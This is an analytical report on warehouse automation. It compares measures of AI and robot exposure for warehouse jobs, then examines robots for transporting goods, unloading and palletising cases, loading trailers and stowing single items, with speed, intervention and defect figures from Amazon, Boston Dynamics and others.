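The number of workers comes from the task-time formula in the first section, and the exposure scores come from news articles. A program searches a large collection of articles on automation, robotics and AI for those close in meaning to the description of each work activity. It gives more weight to articles with a neutral tone, on the theory that they report facts, such as "the warehouse implemented AMRs" (autonomous mobile robots), rather than opinions, such as "robots will save the workforce." An average over two years gives each activity a score between 0 and 1.

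The activities that come out on top are mostly not the heavy ones:

| Activity | Full-time equivalents | In the most exposed 15%? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving materials, equipment or supplies | 261,300 | No |
| Loading shipments or materials | 161,000 | No |
| Sorting materials or objects | 132,200 | No |
| Marking materials for identification | 122,000 | Yes |
| Packaging objects for shipping | 63,800 | No |
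| Monitoring cargo areas | 47,300 | Yes |
| Reviewing work orders or schedules | 45,700 | Yes |
| Recording shipping information | 33,500 | Yes |

Labelling, monitoring and paperwork make up most of the 17%, while moving, loading and packing fall outside it. This is roughly what we would expect from a score for AI in general, since software can do much of the paperwork without handling any goods. *Who Counts as Exposed?* goes further and defines mainly physical tasks as not exposed in its AI index.

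Marking goods accounts for a third of the total, and that estimate is probably too high. Halving that estimate would reduce the total to about 306,000, or 14% of the workforce. The cut-off is also relative, so some activities will always be in the top 15%, however little or much AI can do. Bouquet and colleagues describe the scores as a reflection of media coverage, which does not show that a business would profit from the technology.

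Their estimate of how much labour each activity takes up is more useful for assessing robots than the rest of their work. Their example is moving materials, which is outside the 17%. If robots took over a tenth of this activity, between 20,000 and 34,000 full-time equivalents would be affected. If they took over 60%, at least 120,000 would be lost. These are scenarios, not forecasts, but they show that robots could replace the most labour in an activity with only a modest AI score.

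### Choosing a measure for the question

The rankings differ because each measure starts from different evidence.

| Measure | Evidence | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sartor and colleagues | Abilities that jobs require and that robotics aims to match | Which jobs, industries and places would more capable robots affect most? |
| Anthropic | Robots demonstrated so far | Can a robot do this task today, and in what kind of setting? |
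| Webb | Patents | Which jobs did earlier robots threaten, and what happened to them? |
| Bouquet and colleagues | Worker surveys and news articles | How much warehouse labour is in activities that the news links to AI? |

The ability-based index is of little use to a warehouse owner who is thinking about automating a packing bench. It scores whole occupations, and its formula adds up capabilities separately, so it can't represent a task that requires several at once. Packing is such a task, because the packer has to see the item, grasp it and fit it into the carton in one movement.

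Sartor and colleagues call their index an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work. It leaves out the current state of the technology, cost, regulation and safety, and does not distinguish between a robot that replaces a worker and one that helps. They also advise reading it "as a ranking, not as an absolute level of exposure". Unlike Anthropic's figures, the score of 1.01 for transportation and material moving therefore can't be turned into a share of working hours. The index also wouldn't show exposure growing over time as robots improve, because the average occupation's score is always set to 0.

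A ranking is enough for some purposes, such as deciding where a retraining programme might be needed first. The paper classifies industries as highly exposed if they score more than half a standard deviation above the average. These industries employ 24% of workers in Kentucky and 23% in Indiana, compared with 12% in New York.

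## Carrying and transporting goods inside a site

Moving materials involves some lifting, but a good part of the work is pushing a cart or driving goods across a flat floor. Robots took over this part long before they could pick up the goods.

### Why carrying came before handling

A warehouse can stock tens of thousands of different products and still move them on only a few types of shelf, pallet and tote. A carrying robot therefore handles the same few kinds of load, whatever the products are. A robot that drives under a shelf and lifts it also doesn't have to work out where or how hard to grip it, because engineers designed the shelf to fit the robot. The owner can make the route easier too, by levelling and marking the floor and keeping people away.

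Mistakes also tend to do less harm in carrying than in gripping. If a carrying robot loses its position, it can usually stop with the goods still upright on top of it, whereas an arm that loses its grip drops the item.

*Robotic Sorting and Handling in Food Manufacturing*, a review of automation in food factories, explains that the autonomy a transport robot needs depends largely on how much four things vary: the way the product is presented, the route, the destination and the activity nearby. A warehouse owner can keep nearly all of these constant when a robot carries a whole shelf, but not when it handles the items on the shelf.

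### Five ways to move goods

| Method | How it finds its way | What the site must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Conveyor | Follows a fixed track | Permanent floor space and a steady flow between the same points |
| Shelf-carrying robot | Reads markers on the floor | A flat, marked floor closed to most staff, and shelves the robot fits under |
| Automated storage grid | Runs on rails | A purpose-built structure and standard bins |
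| Cart robot that meets the picker | Compares what its sensors detect with a map | Clear aisles, wireless coverage and a link to the order software |
| Driverless forklift | Uses lasers or cameras with a map or reflectors | Sound pallets, agreed pick-up points and an even floor |

Few alternatives work better than conveyors when thousands of cartons a day travel between the same two places. The food review likewise finds fixed equipment effective where start, destination and route are stable. But a jam holds up everything behind it, forklifts can't drive across the belt, and moving the conveyor after a layout change requires construction work.

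Vehicles are more flexible, some more than others. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) distinguishes automated guided vehicles, which keep to predefined paths, from autonomous mobile robots, which can adapt their route to what they detect. If someone leaves a pallet in the aisle, a guided vehicle stops until someone moves it, while an autonomous robot drives around it if there is room.

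With shelf-carrying robots, pickers no longer have to walk to the shelves, and the owner can add robots one at a time as orders grow. The main difficulty is congestion, since hundreds of robots may need the same crossings and queue at the same stations. *Collision avoidance and path finding in a robotic mobile fulfillment system* (2025) describes how software keeps adjusting the robots' routes to shorten trips and avoid jams. Workers also need a step ladder to reach the top rows of Amazon's shelves, which are about 8 feet (2.4 metres) up.

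Automated storage grids bring a single bin instead. In the AutoStore system, bins stand in deep stacks and robots on top of the structure hoist them out. In a related system from the French company Exotec, robots climb the racks. Both save a lot of floor space and can deliver the bin at a comfortable height. In a deep stack, however, a robot has to move the upper bins to reach the bottom one, and anything too big for a bin must be stored elsewhere. MHW Magazine's *Warehouse robots boost picking speeds tenfold at US distribution centre* describes an Exotec system that handles more than 14,000 products, though presumably not long pipes, for First Supply, a plumbing and heating wholesaler.

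Cart robots require the fewest changes to a building. With an ordinary pushcart, the picker has to walk to the packing area after every batch of orders. *Picking Operations in Warehouses with Dynamically Arriving Orders* (2024) analyses an arrangement in which the full robot cart drives there by itself and an empty one meets the picker in the aisle. Two robots per picker are usually enough to avoid waiting. The picker still walks from shelf to shelf, and the carts add obstacles in narrow aisles. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024) cites research in which the results depended strongly on the carts' capacity and speed and on the mix of people and robots.

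Driverless forklifts move whole pallets, including up to high racks, and suit long, repetitive trips such as those from the dock to storage. Their carrying job is the hardest of the five because the forks must enter two narrow openings in a wooden pallet that people have dropped, dragged and repaired. A broken board or a loose strip of plastic film can block an opening or make it look blocked to a sensor. When this happens, a human driver shifts the forks a little and tries again.

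Ramps and mixed traffic are difficult because a loaded truck can't brake hard. If the load starts to shift when the truck slows at more than 1 metre per second squared, the truck needs v²/2a = 2 metres to stop from a speed of 2 metres per second. On the way down a 5% ramp, gravity cancels about half of the braking, so the distance doubles to 4 metres. Around people, the truck has to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance its sensors show to be clear. Halving its speed cuts the stopping distance to a quarter but doubles the time each trip takes. A buyer should therefore ask how many pallets an hour the truck moves, and how many interventions it needs, at a site with similar pallets, slopes and foot traffic.

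### From Kiva to more than a million robots

The best-known shelf-carrying robots came from Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company that Amazon bought in 2012. Kiva left the grasping to people. Its low, flat machines slid under a shelf, lifted it and carried it to a worker, who picked out items as different as a book and a bottle of shampoo.

Amazon began developing a successor two years later. According to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), the new robot, Hercules, was about 20 centimetres high instead of 30, which left more room for stock, and had half as many parts. It could carry about 567 kilograms. In 2017 Amazon installed it at six European sites within three months. The rollout was this quick partly because the robot needed no information about the products.

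Amazon later announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, at a site in Japan, and that its network of robots covered more than 300 facilities. BTW Media dates the delivery to June 2025. The company's latest figure is still "more than a million", which Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, gave in an October 2026 interview reported by 虎嗅网. Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, suggests "maybe even 1.5 million", but this is his own loose estimate.

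These round numbers are too imprecise to calculate how fast the fleet is growing. When Amazon presented a new picking robot in May 2025, it still cited more than 750,000 robots, and it is very unlikely to have added 250,000 in the following month. A count of robots deployed may also include some that Amazon has since retired.

Most of the million robots move and transport goods, and only a few thousand are arms that can grasp products or parcels, according to Dresser. When an arm fails to get an item off a shelf, a transport robot may have to take the entire shelf to a person, which adds a trip and some congestion, according to 虎嗅网.

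### Closed floors and shared floors

Hercules and a stronger model, Titan, work in areas that only authorised specialists may enter. Hercules finds its position from a grid of markers on the floor and takes general directions from central software. Its forward-facing camera can tell people from shelves and other robots, but Amazon still keeps most staff out, which makes traffic predictable and lets the robots drive close together. The closed area is built for robots, so this kind of carrying would count as E1 on Anthropic's scale.

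Proteus, a robot Amazon unveiled in 2022, moves among people, using sensors to detect and avoid obstacles. It carries parcel carts weighing up to nearly 400 kilograms. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) reports that Proteus is used at 25 US sites, and only in their dock areas, while The Robot Report's *Proteus gets natural-language ability as Amazon expands European robot deployments* (2026) gives the number as 24. Four years after the unveiling, that is about 8% of the 300 facilities in Amazon's robot network.

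A new version can work across the whole warehouse floor and take instructions in ordinary language. In June 2026 Amazon was still testing it in its laboratories, with the first European sites due in the first half of 2027. This is good evidence of what Amazon expects to be possible, but it doesn't yet show that the new version can work reliably in a busy aisle.

### How much output rises when the walking stops

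Suppose a picker needs time t for each item, and walking takes up a share s of it. Without the walking, each item takes (1 − s)t, so output per hour rises by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1/\big((1-s)\,t\big)}{1/t} = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

Estimates of s are fairly consistent. The table compares those in *Solving the Joint Order Batching and Picker Routing Problem for Large Instances* (2020) and *Logistics Systems Design*, a teaching text from Georgia Tech.

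| Share of a picker's time | *Solving the Joint Order Batching and Picker Routing Problem* | *Logistics Systems Design* |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling | 55% | 50% |
| Searching | 15% | 20% |
| Taking the item | 10% | 15% |
| Paperwork, setting up and other work | 20% | 15% |

*Joint Order Selection, Allocation, Batching and Picking for Large Scale Warehouses* (2024) also puts travel at about 50%, citing a work from 2010. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because research papers tend to take these shares from older works instead of timing pickers at a particular site. An owner can easily get a better figure by following a few pickers with a stopwatch for a day.

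With s = 0.5 the limit is 2, and with s = 0.55 it is 2.2. *Collision avoidance and path finding in a robotic mobile fulfillment system* reports gains of "up to twofold" from shelf-carrying robots, consistent with these limits. If the system also shows the worker exactly where to reach, it eliminates most of the searching. With a combined s of 0.7, the limit is 3.3.

Workers sometimes have to wait for a robot. If a picker handles 60 items an hour and spends 33 of the 60 seconds per item walking, eliminating the walking would cut the time per item to 27 seconds and raise output to 133 items an hour. A 6-second wait for each item would reduce that to 109. Congestion among the robots can cause such waits. Amazon expects its traffic-control model, DeepFleet, to improve its robots' travel time by 10%, but output per picker will rise only where pickers are now waiting for shelves. Elsewhere, the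 benefit is that fewer robots can do the same work.

The formula can also be used to check suppliers' claims. Exotec claims that its robots made picking at First Supply ten times as fast as manual work. To achieve this, the system would have to eliminate 90% of the picker's time. Under the 2020 breakdown, that means eliminating all walking, searching and paperwork, with no waiting. Under Georgia Tech's figures, even this would make picking only 6.7 times as fast. First Supply's pickers may have had unusually long walks, or the claim may compare something other than output per worker, but a buyer shouldn't plan on a tenfold gain.

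*Dynamic AGV Task Allocation in Intelligent Warehouses* (2023) repeats a more modest claim, that robots which carry while people pick can cut picking costs by up to 40%. To save that much through labour time alone, the robots would have to eliminate nearly three-quarters of the walking. The 40% figure looks like a best case, since pickers still walk between shelves and the robots also cost money.

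The gain for the whole site is smaller because picking accounts for only part of warehouse labour, up to 60% according to the 2020 paper. Walking during picking is therefore at most 0.6 × 0.55 = 33% of all labour, so eliminating it would raise output per worker across the site by a factor of no more than 1.5. Amazon estimates a 25% productivity improvement at its newest type of site, which combines eight robotic systems, although the comparison is probably with older sites that already had shelf-carrying robots.

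Software problems can also reduce the gain. The fleet has to receive every order in time and have an accurate record of what is on each shelf. If the record is wrong, a robot may deliver a shelf without the item on it. In MHW Magazine's *Robots alone will not fix warehouse operations, says Exotec*, Exotec warns that projects disappoint when robots don't fit in with existing systems and workflows. As a supplier, Exotec has some interest in blaming the customer's software, but its other warning is hard to dismiss. Large projects can take years, and customers may be ordering different things by the time the robots start.

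### What people still carry

Wheels don't work on ordinary stairs. Legged robots can climb them, but carrying a washing machine up a narrow staircase also means tilting it, turning it on the landing and keeping it off the walls, often with a second person.

A robot delivering to a doorstep has to deal with steps, gates, dogs and unfamiliar paths. TechSpot's *Amazon hits 1 million warehouse robots, nearly matching its human workforce* reported in July 2025 that Amazon was experimenting with humanoids for the last stretch of a delivery. Amazon has also bought RIVR, which works on robots for doorstep delivery, according to Robotics Press' *Amazon*. Both moves show that Amazon is interested, but they do not show that robots can deliver parcels reliably.

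Crowded shop floors are difficult for robots because customers stop without warning, leave trolleys in the way and bring small children. The closest evidence comes from hospitals. *Autonomous Robots for Services* describes a Japanese robot that carries luggage and documents there. The robot predicts where obstacles will be over several time spans at once and adjusts its movement accordingly. In experiments it moved through a real hospital without problems. The food review mentions a robot that identifies and transports supermarket products using barcodes. Both are research projects, and neither shows that a robot could restock a supermarket while it is crowded with customers.

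Carrying suits robots mainly because the load is always the same, but this isn't true of odd loads such as a sofa, a roll of carpet or a bundle of pipes. A person can often solve this by strapping the object to a standard cart or pallet, which the robot then moves. The awkward work of loading and securing the object is still done by hand.

Carrying is simplest at small sites, but the case for robots there is often the weakest. According to BTW Media, a fleet depends not only on the machines but also on floor preparation, wireless coverage, charging, spare parts, software and maintenance. Many of these cost nearly as much for five robots as for fifty. In a stockroom where three pickers spend 55% of their time walking, robots could save the work of at most 1.65 people, and probably less, because the walks in a small room are short.

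## Unloading, stacking and loading cases

Unlike a robot that carries shelves, a robot that unloads a trailer has to grip the goods. Cartons make this easier, because products as different as shoes, jeans and microwaves all arrive in cardboard boxes with flat sides. Robots now unload such boxes every day at working speed. Stacking boxes on pallets is easy for a robot if they are identical and much harder if they are mixed. Filling a trailer with loose boxes is harder still.

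### How a robot empties a trailer

At DHL, the logistics company that helped develop Stretch, workers start the job by using a tablet to steer the robot from its charger to the dock door, according to Automated Warehouse's *From case unloading to picking and beyond with DHL and Boston Dynamics*. A telescopic conveyor behind the robot extends into the trailer as the robot moves forward. DHL says the robot unloads 700 cases an hour, which leaves about five seconds to find, choose, grip and put down each one.

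The robot finds boxes with cameras on a mast next to its arm. Boston Dynamics designed the mast to move independently of the arm, so the cameras can locate the next box while the arm is still putting down the previous one. Nobody has to enter the box sizes beforehand.

The robot has to choose the next box carefully, because pulling out a low one can bring down those above it. *Planning, Learning and Reasoning Framework for Robot Truck Unloading* (2019), about an earlier machine with an arm and a scoop, adds that the software has no information about each box's weight and has to plan fast enough to keep the boxes flowing. *Learning Optimal Decision Making for an Industrial Truck Unloading Robot* (2021) treats the job as a series of choices between picking boxes from the wall and sweeping them off the floor.

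Stretch grips by suction. A pump lowers the pressure inside the cups, and the air outside presses the box against them with a force

$$F = \Delta p \cdot A$$

where Δp is the pressure difference and A the sealed area. The heaviest box that Stretch accepts, at 23 kilograms, weighs about 226 newtons. If the pressure in the cups is half an atmosphere lower than outside (about 50,000 pascals), 45 square centimetres of contact are just enough to hold it from above. A real gripper needs several times that, because the arm accelerates and cardboard leaks air. A wrinkled plastic bag leaks far more, which is one reason why bags are difficult. Sensors also weigh each box as it rises, according to Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics Stretch unloads shipping containers for DHL*. The robot stops if a box is too heavy, and moves its arm more slowly with heavy boxes so as not to throw them.

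The arm then places the box on the conveyor, with the label facing a scanner if necessary. It can also grip several boxes at once and space them out on the belt. If a box falls, the cameras usually detect it on the floor and the arm picks it up. After the last box, Stretch backs out by itself, and a person drives it to the next door.

### Which boxes and trailers are suitable

Boston Dynamics' *Heavy Lifting for Peak Throughput* (2026) gives these limits for Stretch:

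| Property | Limit |
|---|---|
| Weight | Up to 23 kg (50 lb) |
| Length of each side | 15 to 91 cm |
| Packaging | Rectangular cardboard boxes with taped or glued flaps; ordinary wear is acceptable |
| Trailer | 20- and 40-foot containers, enclosed trailers, curtain-sided trailers |
| Temperature | 5 to 45 °C |

In a company webinar, Boston Dynamics product manager Grant Aylward argued for robots partly because a container can be at 0 degrees in winter and 110 in summer. If he meant Fahrenheit, that is −18 °C and 43 °C. The summer temperature is just within the robot's temperature range, but the winter one is far below it, so a buyer in a cold region should ask whether the robot can work in winter.

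Aylward also said that Stretch doesn't move tyres, canoes or plastic bags, and that his team is still working on the messy loads in parcel trucks. When boxes are soaked, the robot calls a person. DHL's staff also have to step in when a box has come open or lost its tape.

Within these limits, the robot can handle quite a lot of disorder. When Boston Dynamics introduced Stretch in 2021, The Robot Report noted that the boxes in its videos looked identical and perfectly stacked, unlike those in most real trucks. DHL later sent the developers wet and dented boxes to practise on, and Stretch now unloads walls of mixed-size boxes, including crushed and wedged ones. It also needs few changes to the dock. Installation takes up to five days, and laser sensors stop the robot if anyone comes too close. On Anthropic's scale, this kind of unloading fits E2 (a structured human workplace) better than E1.

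### What 50 million boxes show about growth

Stretch robots have unloaded 50 million boxes since January 2023, almost four years ago. At their present rate of 800,000 a week, that would take about 62 weeks, so the robots must have been far slower or far fewer at first. These figures don't show whether the weekly number is still rising, because it could have reached 800,000 a year ago and stayed there.

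Boston Dynamics reached its first million boxes in August 2023, and Aylward gave the total as 25 million in a webinar that Boston Dynamics (2026) dates to 25 February.

| Period | Boxes unloaded | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2023 | 1 million | about 30,000 |
| August 2023 to February 2026 | 24 million | about 180,000 |
| February to December 2026 | 25 million | about 625,000 |

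Half of all the boxes the robots have ever unloaded therefore came in the last 40 weeks. Aylward put the weekly number at roughly half a million in February, so it has since risen by about 60%. Some of this increase may be seasonal, since customers can run the robots on extra shifts and at weekends before Christmas. A comparison with next February's figure would show how much.

The number of boxes handled can also grow at a different rate from the number of robots, and Boston Dynamics' brochure and webinar don't give the fleet size. Aylward considers Stretch an easy choice for a site that receives a million cases a year. If each robot handles about that many, the earlier estimate of forty machines is about right. The true number is higher if many of them are idle for part of the day.

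Customers plan much larger deployments than this. DHL had 10 Stretch robots in June 2025 and plans to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Bloomberg's *UPS Buys Hundreds of Robots to Unload Trucks in Automation Push* (2025) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that UPS will spend $120 million on 400 unloading robots, and links the order to Pickle. Like Stretch, Pickle's robot has one arm and lifts boxes of up to 50 pounds, but it has a conveyor on board. These plans may take years to carry out, and people still do most truck unloading, according to Bloomberg.

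The boxes moved so far are also not a random sample, because customers decide which trailers to give the robot. Many of the boxes hold clothes or shoes. 송 (2026), in *보스턴 다이내믹스 스트레치, 5,000만 상자 하역 돌파…주당 80만 상자를 로봇이 내린다*, puts the boxes' total weight at 485,000 tonnes. That averages just under 10 kilograms a box, less than half the permitted weight.

### Speed and interventions

Stretch's speed depends on the load. Aylward gives about 500 cases an hour for 50-pound boxes, and 800 to 900 across a full trailer when the robot can take several at once. The brochure's range is 600 to 800. DHL thinks a person may be faster than Stretch for the first hour but can't keep up that pace for two hours.

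The earlier estimate of 500 an hour over all operating hours is at the bottom of this range, even though the average box is fairly light. The robots must therefore have spent much of that time waiting, stopped or working below these speeds. Interventions could account for the difference. If a robot unloads r cases an hour while running, needs help with a share p of them, and stands still for time t on each occasion, its actual rate is

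$$R = \frac{1}{1/r + p\,t}$$

With r = 700 and three-minute stops (0.05 hours), one intervention per thousand cases lowers the rate to 676 an hour, and one per hundred lowers it to 519. Waiting for trailers would also lower the rate, so the average speed doesn't show how often people have to help. Le Fil Robotique lists average speed, interventions and cost per case among the figures missing from the launch of the second version of Stretch.

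In that version, Boston Dynamics lowered and recessed the emergency stop button and changed the panels, because a falling case could trigger a safety stop or break a panel. It also removed 81% of the internal wiring, about 800 metres, and cut the time for replacing a drive wheel unit from a day to about an hour. These changes suggest that quite a few stops were not caused by boxes that were hard to grip.

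Before calling unloading automated, an assessor should ask for a month of records from a dock with similar freight, including:

- cases per hour, measured from opening the trailer to emptying it
- interventions per trailer, and the minutes each one took
- the share of trailers that staff unloaded by hand because the robot couldn't

The third figure, the share of trailers the robot gets, matters because a robot that empties every trailer it gets may still leave half the work to people if it gets only half the trailers. Boston Dynamics finishes each installation with an acceptance test, so the assessor should also ask what the robot must do to pass. Automated Warehouse's *Randa Apparel deploys Pickle Robot to unload trucks* gives 800 to 1,200 cases as the usual load at one Pickle customer, so one good container isn't enough to show a faultless run of 3,000 cases, which would take about three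 containers.

### Stacking identical and mixed cases

Factories have used robots to palletise identical cases for decades, because the task requires almost no decisions. For example, if every case is 40 cm long, 30 cm wide and 25 cm high, eight of them exactly cover a 120 × 80 cm pallet, and six layers make a stack 1.5 metres high. An engineer can work out the 48 positions once, and the arm then repeats them for every pallet. It doesn't need a camera if each case arrives at the same spot, facing the same way.

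Mixed cases take away most of these advantages. Boxes of different heights don't form a flat layer, so the next box may rock or bridge a gap. The robot also has to account for weight. In DHL's example, an order for Walmart has three heavy cases and five light, fragile ones, and the robot mustn't put laundry detergent on top of crisps.

The order of arrival makes this worse. If those eight cases come down a conveyor in random order, the chance that the three heavy ones come first is 1 in 56. A robot with room to set five cases aside could always wait for the heavy ones. Without that room, it has to start with whatever comes and keep part of the pallet free, which can leave the load lopsided or full of gaps.

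AmbiStack, a stacking system from the Californian company Ambi Robotics, has to find places for boxes it hasn't seen before. The company compares the method to a chatbot writing a sentence, with the boxes on the conveyor as the available words. Other suppliers are turning mixed palletising into a standard product. RoboticsTomorrow's *Jacobi Robotics Signs Collaboration with ABB Robotics to Bring AI-Powered Palletizing* (2026) announces that ABB, a large maker of industrial robots, will offer Jacobi's software for mixed palletising, with live demonstrations at two trade fairs. The announcement shows that suppliers expect demand, but it doesn't show how reliably the robots stack.

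Boston Dynamics wants Stretch to collect cases from the racks as well, a task that takes up 15% of DHL's labour, compared with just over 10% for unloading. The robot could fetch the heavy cases first, though it might have to drive further. Boston Dynamics' *Building Every Order With Power and Precision* (2026) describes mixed pallets up to 1.8 metres tall but gives no stacking speed. The robot needs aisles at least 3 metres wide, and working in narrower aisles and cold stores is a goal for later development.

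For identical cases, an assessor mainly needs to check that the cases really are identical and find out how long it takes to switch to another product. Mixed palletising requires a harder test. The supplier should build a full day's pallets from the site's own orders, with the cases in the sequence in which they normally arrive. The assessor should then count the pallets that someone had to restack and the cases that were crushed by the time they reached the customer.

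### Connecting the unloader to the stacker

On 30 June 2026, Ambi Robotics (2026) and Pickle announced that they had linked their machines. Pickle's robot unloads the trailer, a conveyor carries the cases away, and AmbiStack scans them and stacks them on pallets. Without such a link, a site may need workers or custom engineering between the two machines.

Workers will still have to deal with jammed packages, labels that won't scan and pallets that need attention, according to News Radio KOTA's *Warehouse robots move packages without human handoff* (2026), although the companies call the combined system fully automated. The article gives no speed or failure rate for the system.

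Linking machines also creates new problems. The cases reach AmbiStack in the order they stood in the trailer, which is rarely the best order for a pallet. When one machine stops, the other soon has to stop too. If each machine runs 95% of the time and stops at random, with no space between them for waiting cases, the pair runs only about 90% of the time. An assessor should therefore ask for the output of the whole line rather than rely on separate results for each machine.

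### Why filling a trailer is harder

Loading requires more precise placement than unloading because the remaining space shrinks with each box and small errors add up. A robot that is unloading gains room with every box it removes, and it doesn't have to place boxes on the conveyor as precisely. A standard container is about 2.35 metres wide inside, so five 46 cm cases fit side by side with 5 cm to spare. If the robot leaves 1 cm between neighbours and at each wall, the six gaps take up 6 cm and the fifth case no longer fits.

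The wall of boxes also has to survive the journey. A column of cases of height h and depth b, standing free and moving as one block, tips over when the truck brakes harder than

$$a = g\,\frac{b}{h}$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². For a column 2.4 metres high and 40 cm deep, this is only 1.6 m/s², and hard braking can be three times as strong. The column stays up only because its neighbours support it, so gaps are dangerous as well as wasteful. A site can avoid the problem by loading whole pallets with forklifts, but the pallets take up space that loose boxes could fill.

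*Tight Robot Packing in the Real World* (2019) describes a robot arm that packs products from a jumbled pile tightly into a small box, which requires highly accurate cameras and movements. The arm also uses its suction tool as a finger to push products. A loading robot could close gaps in the same way, but pushing a 20-kilogram carton against a wall of others is riskier than nudging a small product.

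The evidence that robots can load loose cartons into trailers is much weaker than the evidence that they can unload them. In Forkliftaction's *Pickle Robot founders see automation as the future*, Pickle's co-founder Meyer describes the company's immediate plans as "load and unload", but a plan doesn't show that its robots can already load. AmbiStack can fill containers as well as pallets, but placing boxes in a container at a fixed station is easier than working deep inside a trailer.

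An assessor should therefore score loading separately from unloading. The supplier should fill several whole trailers with the site's usual mix of cartons, including the top row and the last metre before the doors, where there is least room to move. The assessor should compare the number of cartons per trailer with what the site's own loaders achieve, and be present when the trailers are opened at their destination.

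## Storing and picking single items

Once someone opens a case, a robot has to grip the products themselves, from books to soft toys, instead of flat cardboard. It also has to fit them between other products without breaking anything. Amazon spent years encouraging research on this problem and has since tested robots for storing and picking in working warehouses, so most of the detailed evidence comes from its own engineers.

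### The contests of 2015 to 2017

*Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest in Seattle in which each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 named products off a shelf. The teams knew all 25 possible products in advance, and most of the shelf's compartments held only one or two items. A team earned 10 to 20 points for each correct pick, plus a small bonus for difficult products, and lost 12 for removing a wrong product. The winning team, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten products correctly and one wrongly, scoring 148 of 190 points. The other 25 teams made 26 correct picks in total.

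A stowing task was soon added to the programme. *Design and Development of an automated Robotic Pick & Stow System* (2017) describes a version in which robots also had 15 minutes to move 12 items from a tote into the compartments of a shelf.

In the last contest, in 2017, robots had 15 minutes to pick 10 of 32 products out of a container. The teams first saw half of the products 45 minutes before each run. According to *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, the winner's grasps succeeded 72% of the time and each attempt took 30 seconds. That is about 86 items an hour from a few dozen products, while a single Amazon warehouse can hold more than a million different products.

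### How Amazon's stowing robot works

Amazon's workers stow items more than 14 billion times a year. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that does this work on the same kind of fabric shelf that the company's mobile robots carry. The shelf has up to 52 bins on one side, each holding a mixture of products. Elastic bands across the openings stop items from falling out while the shelf is moving, but they also block the robot's view and its gripper.

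The engineers set out to build a system that could stow 80% of the items in the warehouse at 300 units per hour, and run for more than 20 hours a day, seven days a week. It works like this:

1. A worker takes items out of incoming totes, checks them for damage and sets aside those the robot can't take, such as liquids. The worker puts the rest on a conveyor, which feeds three robot cells.
2. Each cell keeps up to 32 items waiting in a wall of slots. The more varied they are, the more likely it is that one of them fits a gap on the next shelf.
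3. Four pairs of cameras photograph the shelf when it arrives. Software that has learned to see past the bands estimates how much room each bin has, including room the robot could make by pushing items together.
4. The software matches an item to a bin. It prefers bins where the item fits straight in, and it looks for the largest item that will go into the smallest sufficient gap.
5. A small arm turns the item to face the right way, while another machine hooks the bands and pulls them aside.
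6. The main arm puts the item into the bin.

In step 3, the robot estimates free space mostly by subtracting the widths of the items from the width of the bin. If a bin is 30 cm wide and its items measure 12, 8 and 5 cm, pushing them together should leave 5 cm. But clothes and padded bags can be squeezed, so estimates from the cameras alone were too low by 3.6 cm on average. Pushing against the items in a bin gave the robot a direct measurement of the room there. Its later estimates for that bin were right on average, though individual estimates could still be off by several centimetres.

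The gripper holds the item between two paddles with built-in conveyor belts. The belts draw the item in and later feed it out into the bin, so the paddles can stay outside the bin. A thin aluminium plank slides out of the gripper to push the items already in the bin to one side, and sensors measure the force. If the plank can't make enough room, the robot sends the item back to the wall of slots.

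People are still faster inside the bin. They hold back the bands and the other items with one hand and push the new item in with the other. The robot makes up most of the difference because one of its machines opens the bands while another fetches the item. A cell like this is built for robots, so it fits E1 on Anthropic's scale, even though the shelves are the ones people use.

### What happened in 100,000 attempts

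Observers labelled the results of the robots' latest 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse. The last column of the table is calculated from the average times in the paper and includes time lost on failed attempts.

| Method | Attempts | Success | Item not stowed, no harm done | Defect | Seconds per successful stow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into free space | 79,795 | 90.7% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 12.4 |
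| After pushing items aside | 20,204 | 66.7% | 23.7% | 9.7% | 23.1 |
| All | about 100,000 | 85.9% | 9.3% | 4.8% | 14.1 |

Pushing items aside nearly doubles the time per stowed item, so the robot's speed depends heavily on how full the shelves are. The robot could send a full shelf away and wait about six seconds for another, but the warehouse would then need more shelves for the same stock.

When the robot had to push, the plank often couldn't get in because an item stood tight against the wall of the bin. In other cases there was less room than appeared in the camera images. In one example, the edge of the bin partly hid a plastic blister pack, which jammed the other items when the plank pushed them. These failures only wasted time. Hudson and colleagues expect some of them even in a mature system, because it is worth trying a doubtful gap, but they want to reduce them from 9% of attempts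 to 3%.

Defects are more serious because a person has to deal with them. In 3.8% of attempts an item fell to the floor, in 0.2% the robot damaged something, and in 0.8% something else went wrong, such as an item sticking out of its bin. The most common cause of drops was a band that the hook had missed or not pulled fully clear, which could sling the item back out. Soft items also caused trouble, such as a toy in a plastic bag that caught on the edge of the bin, bent downwards and slid off. The force sensors could hardly detect this because the toy gave way.

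Falls caused more than a quarter of the damage. Another 14% involved books, whose pages folded back when they hit a neighbouring item, and 10% involved light boxes that the gripper crushed because it squeezed everything equally hard. A gentler grip for light items should prevent the crushing fairly easily. Books look harder to protect, since even a very small overlap can bend the pages.

At these rates and the robots' average speed, each robot drops about ten items an hour and damages one about every 90 minutes. If robots stowed 80% of Amazon's 14 billion items at the same damage rate, they would damage about 32 million a year. Hudson and colleagues give no defect rates for people, who also drop things, so it isn't clear how much worse the robots are. But they write that damage has to be very rare for the system to be commercially viable, and that further expansion requires a much stronger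 focus on defects.

The comparison of speeds is more favourable to the robots. In March 2025 they stowed an average of 224 units per hour, 8% fewer than the 243 stowed by people on the same floor. Comparing them on the same floor is reasonably fair, because stowing rates vary with the incoming items and how full the shelves are. However, the robots received only items that a worker had approved. People were very fast with small items but slower with large ones, and they lost time crouching or climbing a step ladder.

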